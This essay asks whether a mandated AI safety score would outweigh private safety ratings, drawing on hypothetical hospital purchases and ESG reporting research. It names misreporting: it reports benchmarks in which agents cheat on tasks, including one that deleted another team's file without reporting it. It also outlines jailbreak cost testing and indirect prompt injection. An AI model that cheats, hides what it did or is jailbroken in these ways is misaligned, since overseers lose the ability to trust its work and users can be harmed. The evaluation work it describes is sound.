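# Whether a mandated AI safety metric would outweigh private safety ratings when the two disagree

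## The question and its terms

An AI safety metric is a number or grade that summarises how safely an AI system behaves in a set of tests. Private organisations already grade AI models, and the companies that build them, using their own methods. Governments may also require developers to publish a standard score. The two kinds of score can disagree about the same system, and buyers who see both will then have to decide which to act on.

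Suppose a hospital is choosing between two AI models to draft discharge notes, and both cost the same and write equally well. Model A scores 80 out of 100 on a government-defined safety measure that every developer must publish, where the average is 70. A private rater gives it only 40. Model B scores 60 on the government's measure and 90 with the private rater. This is a conflict case because the official and private scores are both public and rank the models in opposite order.

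Few hospitals could settle the matter by testing both models themselves. They rely on state licensing agencies to assess physicians' competence, but the United States has no such agency for AI, as *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) notes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has jurisdiction over many, but not all, medical AI systems as medical devices, according to *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* by Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026).

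The hospital's numbers are invented because no mandated AI safety metric exists yet. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the US laws and bills on outside evaluation of AI as of October 2026. The list includes compulsory audits, voluntary licences, a register of auditors and a feasibility study, but no duty to publish a common safety score.

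### Metrics, ratings, audits and certificates

A mandated metric is a measure that the government defines and that firms in scope must publish, whether the result is good or bad. A private rating is a score or grade that a non-government body gives using its own method. For example, the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, gives AI companies letter grades and places the French developer Mistral last.

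Some private ratings are solicited, meaning the rated firm asks for the rating and can often withhold it. Others are unsolicited, and the rater publishes them without the firm's consent. The difference affects how often conflict cases arise. Nipper, Ostermaier and Theis (2022) observe in *Mandatory Disclosure of Standardized Sustainability Metrics* that companies can choose which sustainability ratings to request and disclose, so they seldom report poor ones. By the same logic, Model A's 40 would probably reach the hospital only if the rating were unsolicited. If developers controlled every private rating, the hospital would mostly see good ratings or none.

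Audits and certificates are distinct from metrics and ratings. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) defines a third-party audit as an outsider's examination of a company's accounts, operations or compliance against established standards. Certification, which often follows, is formal recognition that the company meets a benchmark. A certificate usually shows only whether a firm passed, while a rating can also rank the firms that pass.

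What a certificate covers also matters. Several large AI companies hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI risk. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, this means that an outside auditor has examined how these companies identify and manage risks, but it does not guarantee that any particular model answers accurately. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, also offers a voluntary AI certification, but according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care*, it covers the hospital's own governance and not the products the hospital uses. Even if both developers and our hospital were certified, the certificates would give the hospital no reason to prefer Model A to Model B.

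Even a model's score may not apply to the version a customer is buying or to its intended use. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should hold only for the version and use that the evaluators examined. If the government's metric covers last year's version of Model A and the private rater tested this year's, the two scores may differ without contradicting each other.

### Four properties that can come apart

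People who call a safety score "official" may mean that it is mandated (the law requires firms to produce it), standardised (the same rules apply to every firm), government-run (a public body does the measuring or operates the scheme), or independently checked (someone other than the developer verifies the result). Existing schemes combine these properties in different ways.

Illinois mandates independent audits but sets no common standard. A law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 requires large developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditors work from each company's own published safety framework (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). Two developers could therefore pass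 their audits while meeting very different safety commitments.

In Connecticut's pilot scheme, the state sets risk standards and approves up to five private organisations to assess AI systems against them, but participation is voluntary for companies. In August 2026 the White House finished a testing framework that the government runs but no law imposes. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had disclosed neither the document nor the metrics, so nobody outside could tell how standardised the tests were. *Market Development* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, offers an older voluntary government scheme, the ENERGY STAR label for efficient products, as a possible model for AI. Two federal agencies run ENERGY STAR and its performance requirements are strict, but companies choose whether to apply.

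A form can also be standard when hardly anyone checks the answers. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks AI vendors the same 23 questions in a document called the FactSheet. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, found that the coalition mainly reviews the answers for completeness, not accuracy. Of the 39 completed FactSheets they read, 21 gave no performance results, so the answers were not comparable even though the questions were identical.

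A mandated metric is by definition standardised, but the definition does not specify who does the measuring or whether anyone checks it. This could matter a good deal to the hospital, since a score of 80 that Model A's developer measured itself is weaker evidence than an 80 from a public laboratory.

### Three senses of "outweigh"

In one sense, the metric outweighs the rating if it influences the buyer's judgement more. HFMA's *Vendor Evaluation Form Template* (2026), for health-care organisations buying AI, has a column for the weight of each criterion. If a hospital gives the mandated metric a weight of 0.6 and the private rating 0.4, a point on the metric counts 1.5 times as much as a point on the rating.

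The hospital may still buy the model that the rater prefers. Model A's total is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64, and Model B's is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 90 = 72. A point on the metric counts for more than a point on the rating, but the models differ by 50 points on the rating and only 20 on the metric. With these weights and a 20-point lead on the metric, Model A scores higher overall only if it trails by less than 30 points on the rating. "Outweigh" can also mean that the metric determines the choice when the two disagree, which it does not do in this example.

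The metric can also work as a gate, a minimum condition that a product must meet before the buyer may consider it. Hospitals already treat some requirements this way. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define 'safe to deploy' for AI?*, the chief medical information officer of a Los Angeles hospital insists on assurance that no unauthorised person can identify its patients from their data. If our hospital refuses any model that scores below 70 on the mandated metric, it rejects Model B and buys Model A without weighing the private ratings.

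The outcome depends on where the hospital sets the minimum score on the mandated metric. If the minimum is 50, both models pass. If the hospital then makes no further use of the metric, it chooses on the private rating alone and buys Model B. A minimum score can therefore make the mandated metric decisive or almost irrelevant to a purchase, and readers can't tell which from the weights on a scoring sheet.

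Evidence about how much influence each endorsement has therefore does not settle which one prevails when they conflict. Bracic and colleagues asked 3,000 US adults to choose between imaginary medical visits in which an AI model diagnosed a rash. On average, FDA approval of the model raised the probability that a respondent chose a visit by 11.1 percentage points, and certification by the Mayo Clinic, a private hospital group, raised it by the same amount. But these averages cover every combination of features, and the researchers caution that they give no insight into any particular combination, such as a model with FDA approval and no Mayo certificate. The respondents also answered as patients, who rarely choose a hospital's software. Performance mattered much more than either endorsement, with a model better than a specialist gaining 32.5 points over one worse than a general practitioner.

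### What buyers would do, and which buyers

Whether a mandated metric would outweigh private ratings is mainly a question about how buyers behave. Whether buyers *should* follow it depends on which score better predicts harm in use, and buyers can misjudge this even with good information. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants decided how far to rely on AI systems of varying quality. Partial disclosure steered them away from the bad systems, but even under full disclosure they relied on AI less than would have benefited them. A hospital's decision to follow one score over the other is therefore weak evidence that the score is right.

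Buyers also differ in how much freedom they have. Public purchasers, such as a city agency or a state-owned hospital, buy under formal procurement rules. Many lack the staff to judge technical claims, and Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies often rely instead on certificates such as SOC 2, which is based on an independent audit of how a firm protects customer data. Government can change how these purchasers buy without regulating the whole industry. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes procurement policy as a possible middle ground between an industry-wide mandate and inaction.

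Companies that buy AI for their own use, such as private hospitals, largely write their own criteria. Those criteria can come to function much like legal requirements. No statute made SOC 2 attestations compulsory, but according to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), large business customers began to demand them from suppliers, and adoption spread through supply chains.

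Companies that deploy a model in their own product are in a different position because they must answer to their own customers. The business magazine Raconteur points out that the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models for the government, does not assess what a model will do in a particular organisation, and that the deployer remains responsible for the deployed service. These companies may also choose the model for their customers. If the hospital buys a patient-records system with Model A already inside, it never compares the two models, because the software company has already done so, perhaps with no hospital in mind.

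### Why sustainability reporting is the usual comparison

Sustainability reporting has a legal metric that competes with private ratings of the same companies, which AI does not yet have. An ESG rating is a private score of a company's environmental, social and governance performance or risk. Kumar, Hiremath and colleagues describe how both credit-rating agencies and newer specialists sell these ratings. The EU taxonomy is the European Union's legal list of activities that count as environmentally sustainable, with criteria for each. Green revenue is the share of a company's revenue that comes from activities meeting those criteria, so a company that earns €30 million of its €100 million revenue from such activities has green revenue of 30 per cent. Companies covered by the reporting rules must publish this figure even if it is zero, whereas an ESG rating is optional.

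The two measures can easily conflict. Nipper and colleagues explain that a company may improve its rating by paying others to cut emissions, but such offsets don't count under the taxonomy. The company also calculates its own green revenue, and in 2022 the law did not yet require anyone to verify the result. Even so, when the researchers showed people acting as investors both measures for the same company, green revenue influenced them more than the rating did where the two disagreed.

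IR Impact's *Why companies and investors need AI performance scorings* (2026) likens the AI scoring it advocates to credit ratings and ESG metrics. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) traces how climate reporting went from inconsistent voluntary disclosure to a common framework and then to a legal duty, and places AI risk disclosure at the start of that path. It also cites research showing that UK listed companies cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European peers once they had to report them. This is evidence that a mandate can change how reporting firms behave, but it does not show whether investors preferred the mandated figure to a private rating.

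There are three views of the AI case. The first is that the mandated metric would prevail, because every developer has to publish it under the same rules and none can hide a bad result. The second is that private ratings would keep their weight, because raters can examine risks that the official metric omits and can revise their methods sooner. The third is that purchasing rules and liability would decide which score counts more, because a buyer who has to satisfy a procurement officer, an insurer or a court may have little freedom to weigh the two.

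## The official tests and private ratings that AI buyers have now

If the hospital looked up real models in December 2026, it would find many private ratings and hardly any official scores. No jurisdiction appears to require developers to publish a standardised AI safety score. Governments test models but leave many of the results unpublished, and most of their tests measure what a model can do in fields such as hacking or chemistry. Private organisations publish scores for dozens of models, and their rankings often differ.

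### How close the law comes to a mandated score

Briefly's *It's kind of jarring*, a repost of a December 2025 Fortune article, describes a California law as the first to require frontier AI companies to disclose safety information about catastrophic risks. A buyer can read two developers' disclosures, but the law provides no common scale for comparing them. Illinois's annual audits also lack a common scale. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, but it doesn't provide a common public score.

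Developers that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also promised the US government that they would work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, much the same access as its own employees have, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. This will give Anthropic's customers more information, but the evaluators' task is to share evidence and reasoned conclusions about one company's models, and buyers can't easily compare these with findings about a competitor's.

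### What the US government tests

The main US testing body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that by late October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

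CAISI used to publish some of its findings. A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) credits it with publishing comparisons of leading Chinese models with American ones, and research on security vulnerabilities. The letter also cites a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June that the White House was reining in the unit. According to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing until the administration had implemented an executive order of 2 June. CAISI had carried out more than 40 evaluations by then. Companies would continue to submit models, but the results would mostly stay inside government.

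The Standing is a small outlet, but a later letter supports its account. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Department on 13 August to complain that CAISI no longer published such results. The restriction was not total, however, because the letter also quotes a July evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which CAISI ran with the UK's AI Security Institute. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyber exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations.

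That finding is typical of what the British institute and its American partner give to outsiders, in that it is specific, alarming and about one model. A buyer choosing between Kimi K3 and another model would also need to know how the other model behaved under the same test. The institute chooses whether to publish such findings, so a model without one may have passed, failed or never been given the test.

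Executive Order 14409, which led to the restriction, sets up voluntary, classified testing of how good models are at hacking. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes the steps. National security agencies build a benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities and set a classified threshold. A model that meets the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks its developer for access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", the firms that get to use it early. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation criticises this arrangement because nobody outside can catch errors.

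Even if the list of covered models became public, it would be a poor safety rating. If the hospital learned that Model A was covered and Model B was not, it would know that Model A was better at hacking, which is a reason for the government to watch it closely. But the hospital still wouldn't know which model was more likely to put a wrong dose in a discharge note, or which had stronger safeguards.

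The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework on 3 August without giving a start date, Wang reported, and had still not published it as of 10 September (CBS News, 2026). Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #79*, a newsletter from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, that the White House decided not to release the framework, so buyers have little reason to expect it soon. They also describe it as a framework for evaluating capabilities, so in its present form it is far from a mandated safety metric.

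Two other official programmes are more open. On 27 July 2026 NIST announced its AI Technology Evaluation, which will grade models' performance in selected areas on data exclusive to the programme (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Developers will find it harder to train a model to the test if they have never seen the data. But the grades measure performance, so a model that is easy to misuse could still get a high grade. NIST also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation during procurement, which could make official tests a direct part of purchasing decisions.

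DualChem comes closest to a safety score. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed it with CAISSI and released it on 28 October 2026. It has 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to synthesise a protein. FedScoop reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally right about half the time, and the best scored about 67 per cent. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

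DualChem results are hard to use as a ranking, because a model with 67 per cent accuracy is more useful than one with 50 per cent both to a chemistry student and to a novice who wants to make a poison. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said that the government would have to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. A mandated metric would need to specify in advance whether higher accuracy counts for or against a developer.

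### Grades for companies

The best-known private rating covers companies, not individual models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is in its fourth edition and comes out twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators. Seven experts read the evidence and graded each company from A to F in six domains, choosing their own weights. The institute then averaged their grades. It keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed on a C or disagreed widely.

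The highest grade was a C+, which went to Anthropic (2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each received a C, and Meta (1.32) received a D+. The Chinese developers Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) each received a D-. Elon Musk's xAI (0.65), China's DeepSeek (0.47) and France's Mistral (0.33) failed.

Four of the nine companies (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not return the institute's survey. The institute graded them anyway from public material, so the index is an unsolicited rating. Not responding can lower a company's grade, because one of the 37 indicators is whether the company took part in the survey.

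Most of the indicators describe how a company behaves, such as whether it protects whistleblowers, supports safety regulation or lets outsiders test its models before release. Only four are sets of benchmark results for the models themselves. This weighting matters to a buyer with a narrow purpose. Meta ranks above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall, but in the current harms domain, which contains those four indicators, Meta received a D- and the two Chinese companies each received a C-. Even that domain includes a company's military work, which has little bearing on a discharge note.

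The index also gives companies some credit for official rules. Its comments on Z.ai attribute the company's rating largely to the Chinese regulatory environment, and one of its indicators is whether a company has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. If a government mandated a safety metric, the institute could add it to the index as an indicator. The official and private scores would then conflict less often, because the private score would be partly based on the official one.

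The grades are also limited by their age, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. A buyer reading them in December would be choosing among models such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, whose earliest private test results date from mid-November.

### Scores for models

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December, explicitly to help users and decision-makers choose a model. The company already ranks models by intelligence. Its safety index combines five evaluations and covers harms that almost everyone condemns, including help with offensive hacking, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and child abuse. It leaves out bias, manipulation and political preference because people disagree about the right answer. It also leaves out data privacy, which a hospital would probably care about a good deal, because the right answer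 depends on context.

Artificial Analysis calculates the score as a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers, with more weight on the first. Without the second, a model that refused everything would get the top score.

A weighted average can give the same score to models that suit different buyers. Suppose, using invented weights, that refusing harmful requests counts for two thirds of the score and answering harmless ones counts for one third. A cautious model that refuses 96 per cent of harmful requests and answers 72 per cent of harmless ones scores 64 + 24 = 88. A more obliging model that refuses 84 per cent and answers 96 per cent also scores 56 + 32 = 88. A city library offering a chatbot to teenagers might prefer the first model, while a hospital might strongly prefer the second, because the first could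 refuse to help with a note about a patient who had taken an overdose.

The index also handles proprietary and open-weight models differently. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the developer's own service, with whatever filters the developer has added. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without such filters, which matches what a determined attacker would face. A hospital that ran an open-weight model behind its own filters would have a safer system than the score indicates.

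FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures in dollars how well AI models resist jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic components, built a toolkit that recombines them automatically, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. They call a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biological weapons. A model's score is the estimated cost to an attacker of finding a universal jailbreak with the toolkit, so a higher score is better.

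For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every field tested, and $24 was enough for one that worked only for hacking. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was also jailbroken for under $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate that finding one would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI cautions that its leaderboard is a floor and doesn't certify that a model is safe. The figures assume an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

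These two measures cover what people ask models to do. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI for safety and security, also looks at what models do unasked while carrying out tasks on their own as agents. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* combines 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. The company writes its own tests, runs them on new releases and publishes every result, but it keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

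One of the benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space on a shared system. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 such scenarios and repeated each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

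Gray Swan's benchmarks do not all favour the same developers. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. The hospital might care most about this benchmark if its model will read letters and files from outside.

Other raters use different scales. MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades chat models against a set of reference models. According to its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a good grade means that a model's risk is as low as that of accessible models available today, or lower, not that the model is free of risk. If the reference models improve, an unchanged model could get a worse grade. Security vendors also publish ratings, such as F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, which score models on common attacks and, separately,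 on multi-step attacks against an agent.

The line between official and private measures is sometimes unclear. Scale AI built DualChem with the government and also supported the list of risks published alongside the Artificial Analysis index. Gray Swan, which runs its own rating, supported the same list. It says it pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to developers, which affects how far buyers should trust it.

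### Where the ratings disagree

Buyers can already see conflicting safety scores without a mandated metric. The Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI both cover OpenAI, Google and xAI. The institute gives Google DeepMind 2.01, close to OpenAI's 2.28 and well above xAI's 0.65. In FAR.AI's tests, Google's and xAI's models both broke for under $300, while breaking OpenAI's would cost an attacker over $14,000, more than 40 times as much. A buyer who read only the institute's grades would see little difference between Google and OpenAI.

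A model can do well on one safety measure and badly on another. GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the two models that withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that METR caught it cheating on software tasks at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested in the same environment. The two findings are compatible because resisting an attacker is different from working honestly for a user. But a bank worried about criminals could cite a respectable source for buying the model, while a software firm worried about sloppy code could cite another for rejecting it.

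A company with a better grade can also have a model that does worse on a particular test. The institute grades Google far above xAI, but in reward hacking tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent of runs, compared with 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. Google's newer Gemini 4 models did better than both, cheating in 8.0 to 19.5 per cent of runs. A single grade for the company can't show how much its models differ.

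The order of the top two companies also differs. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 2.66 to 2.28 in the institute's index, but in Gray Swan's test OpenAI's best model had a cheating rate of 0.8 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's best. Chance may account for some of the gap in cheating rates. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the test results) of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

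A mandated metric would therefore join private ratings that already disagree with one another. If the government chose to measure resistance to jailbreaks, its score for GPT-5.6 Sol would probably agree with FAR.AI's and conflict with METR's finding. Whether a buyer saw the official score and a private rating disagree would depend on which private source the buyer read, and a developer's sales staff would have an incentive to recommend the one that favored their product.

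The table lists the main measures as they stood in early December 2026. No law requires anyone to publish any of these results.

| Measure | Who runs it | What it tests | Scale | Are results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI model evaluations | US government (NIST) | Capabilities and security of frontier models | Written findings | Mostly not since June 2026 |
| Voluntary framework and Executive Order 14409 | White House and national security agencies | Frontier capabilities, especially hacking | Classified threshold for hacking; other metrics undisclosed | No |
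| AI Technology Evaluation | US government (NIST) | Performance in selected areas | Grades | Programme announced in July 2026; test data exclusive to it |
| DualChem | Scale AI with CAISSI | Answers to chemistry questions with harmful and harmless uses | Percentage correct | Overall results yes, questions no |
| AI Security Institute evaluations | UK government | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Written findings | Some |
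| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Nine companies' safety practices, on 37 indicators | Letter grades down to F | Yes, except individual experts' grades |
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Artificial Analysis | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | Average weighted towards refusals | Yes |
| AI Security Leaderboard | FAR.AI | Resistance of four models to jailbreaks | Attacker's cost in dollars (higher is better) | Yes, though some attacks stay private |
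| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Gray Swan | Misuse, safeguards and agents' behaviour, on 17 benchmarks | Separate result for each benchmark, such as the percentage of runs with cheating (lower is better) | Yes, except test items |

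## The case that a mandated metric would prevail

A hospital that consulted every rater in the table would have to compare dollars, letter grades and percentages, and learn what each rater tests, before it could tell whether two of them really disagreed. A mandated metric would save it much of that work, which is the simplest reason to expect buyers to follow the official score. Supporters can also argue that developers could not hide a bad result, that other buyers would see the same number, and that an official score is easier to defend if a purchase goes wrong.

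### One rule for every developer

The advantage of a mandated metric is that it would cover every developer. The hospital could compare Model A's 80 with Model B's 60 and know that the gap does not come from a difference in method. A private rater also applies one method to everything it rates, but it rates only some developers, so a hospital with an unrated company on its shortlist has to turn to another rater with another scale.

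Investors have a similar problem with ESG ratings. In *CFA Institute Survey Report on the ESG Regulatory Framework in the EU*, Silvestri and Kamerling (2024) found that investment professionals did not consider the ratings helpful, because the results vary so much and investors do not trust the methods. But the respondents also criticised the official disclosures. Asked about the main challenges of the EU taxonomy, 37 per cent chose the complexity of the information and 35 per cent chose the lack of reliable, comparable data. Only 2.7 per cent of the members who received the survey gave valid responses, so the 435 who did may hold stronger views than most. Still, their complaints suggest that a mandate makes products easy to compare only if the required disclosure is short. A single safety score would make comparison easier than a long official questionnaire would.

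Share prices offer some evidence that investors value a common standard. The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) specify what companies covered by EU law must report on environmental, social and governance matters. *Do investors value mandatory sustainability reporting standards?* (Michelon, 2026) describes a study of four events in the development and adoption of these standards. Over the three days around each event, the average company's shares returned 0.301 per cent more than expected, worth about €17.8 million.

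The differences between companies support the comparability argument better than the average price reaction does. Prices rose more for companies whose earlier disclosures were poor, and where companies had reported similar issues inconsistently. Investors seem to have expected the standards to help most where voluntary reporting had been least useful to them. The reaction was weaker for companies whose disclosures looked good relative to their environmental performance, perhaps because investors thought the standards would expose the gap. Prices fell on news that the EU would weaken or delay the standards, although Michelon advises caution about that result. If AI buyers resemble these investors, the disagreement among today's safety ratings is a reason to think they would welcome a common measure.

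Other researchers have found negative reactions to the same reforms. Boungou and Dufau (2025), in *Shareholder wealth effects of corporate sustainability reporting regulations*, used data on 19,443 firms in OECD countries and found that EU companies underperformed the others after the new rules. Their data run from January 2020 to February 2024, so the energy shock that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine may explain part of the gap. *US capital market consequences of the Brussels Effect* documents significant falls in the share prices of American companies that the EU's reporting directive would cover.

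These results may be consistent, because a share price reflects both the benefit of better information to investors and the company's expected cost of complying. In *ESG Disclosure and Green Investment in the EU*, Levels (2026) reviewed 99 publications and concluded that companies with better disclosure or performance generally find it easier or cheaper to raise money. But the evidence is fragmented, and markets also seem to anticipate compliance costs.

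Even a clearly positive reaction would not show which score investors follow. An investor could welcome a reporting standard because it gives rating agencies better data, and still use the ratings. The green-revenue experiment is more direct evidence because it made the two measures disagree.

Governments can also scale back a standard after buyers have come to rely on it. On 3 July 2026, the European Commission adopted revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) with fewer mandatory data points, according to EY's *European Commission adopts revised ESRS for sustainability reporting* (2026).

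### No bad results left out

Developers can choose which solicited ratings to publish, but they would have to publish a mandated metric even if it embarrassed them. Whether this gives the metric an advantage depends on how buyers interpret a developer's silence about its ratings. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed in 1981 that silence may not protect a seller with bad news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains the reasoning, known as the unravelling argument.

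Suppose five developers have private ratings of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and each can publish or withhold its own. If all five stay silent, a buyer can only assume that each has the average, 50, so the developer with 90 gains by publishing. The four silent developers now average 40, so the one with 70 publishes. The remaining three average 30, so the one with 50 publishes. The last two average 20, so the one with 30 publishes, and the buyer can infer that the only silent developer has the 10.

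If this always happened, a mandate would add nothing, because buyers would already know every score. But the argument assumes that publishing costs nothing, that buyers can verify what a developer publishes, and that they know the developer has a result to publish. The last assumption may often be false for AI developers. If the hospital does not know whether a developer ever asked for a rating, it cannot tell a developer hiding a bad rating from one that has none.

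Developers may also stay silent when they do not know what their audience wants, a case that CLS Blue Sky Blog discusses. A model that refuses many requests might suit a library but not a hospital, so its developer might prefer not to publish the refusal rate.

Buyers must also treat silence as bad news, and many do not. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a game where a sender chose whether to reveal private information to a receiver. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback. Brendel reviewed the literature on unravelling and also concluded that buyers' failure to read silence as a sign of poor quality is an essential reason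 sellers get away with withholding information.

Hospitals are unlikely to get much of the feedback that made players more suspicious, because a hospital may choose a model for discharge notes only once in several years and never learn what rating a developer withheld. An official could also easily assume that the performance results missing from the GovAI Coalition's FactSheets were left out by accident. Under a mandate, buyers would not have to guess why a score was missing, because developers would have to publish even bad scores.

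Withholding can still matter when both conflicting scores are public, because the developer may have chosen which private rating to show. Suppose two raters independently assess a model, and each is equally likely to score it 10 points too high or 10 points too low. The developer publishes the higher score. At least one rater scores the model too high in three of the four possible combinations, so the published score is 10 points too high three times out of four and 10 points too low otherwise. On average, it is 5 points too high. If Model B's developer chose its rating this way, the hospital should trust the rating of 90 less than the mandated score of 60, even if both tests are equally accurate.

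Model A's rating of 40 is probably unsolicited, so the same suspicion does not apply to it. The argument from withholding is therefore strong only against solicited ratings.

Compulsory information can also be poor. Levels notes that mandates bring in companies that would otherwise stay silent, but the weaker ones may respond with boilerplate. A number leaves less room for boilerplate than a written report, provided somebody checks the number.

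### A number that every buyer can see

Buyers may also follow the mandated metric because they expect other buyers to. A hospital can benefit from using the same model as its neighbours, since staff who move between hospitals need no retraining and the hospitals can share advice when something goes wrong. If a hospital expects the others to choose by the mandated metric, it has a reason to do so too, even if it doubts the metric's accuracy.

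Morris and Shin (2002) modeled this situation in *Social Value of Public Information*. Each person in a large group chooses a number. People lose if their number is far from a true value that nobody knows, such as a product's real safety, and they also lose if it is far from everyone else's. A parameter *r*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the second loss matters compared with the first.

Everyone sees the same public signal, and each person also has a private signal that nobody else sees. Each signal is the true value plus a random error, and its precision is 1 divided by the variance of that error. If *a* is the precision of the public signal and *b* the precision of the private one, each person's best choice is a weighted average of the two signals. The weight on the public signal is

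*a* / (*a* + *b*(1 − *r*)).

When *r* is 0, people care only about the truth and weight each signal by its precision. If *a* and *b* are both 1, the public signal gets half the weight. If *r* rises to 0.5, the public signal gets 1/1.5, or two thirds, although it is no more accurate than before.

The extra weight comes from people's guesses about one another. Suppose everyone begins by weighting the two signals equally. Our hospital's best estimate of the true value is halfway between its private signal and the public one, and this is also its best guess at the average private signal that others have received. But the others give half their weight to the public signal, which the hospital can also see, so it expects their average choice to lie three quarters of the way from its private signal to the public one. With *r* at 0.5, its best choice is midway between that point and its own estimate,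 which means a weight of 0.625 on the public signal. If the others reason the same way, the best weight rises to about 0.656, and further rounds of reasoning bring it closer to two thirds.

This applies loosely to Models A and B if we suppose that only our hospital has seen the private ratings, perhaps because it paid a consultant for them. With equal weights, Model A scores 60 and Model B scores 75. With two thirds of the weight on the mandated metric, Model A rises to 66.7 and Model B falls to 70, so the hospital still buys Model B. The metric needs more than five sevenths of the weight to reverse the decision, which in the model requires *r* to be above 0.6. The hospital would then have to care more about matching other buyers than about choosing the safer product.

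People also respond to the public signal less than the model predicts. In *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information*, Cornand and Heinemann (2010) ran a two-player version of the game with 288 people, mostly students in Strasbourg. The players in each pair had to guess a hidden number using one shared hint and one private hint each, all within 10 of the number. When earnings depended only on guessing the number, players gave the two hints about equal weight, as the theory predicts.

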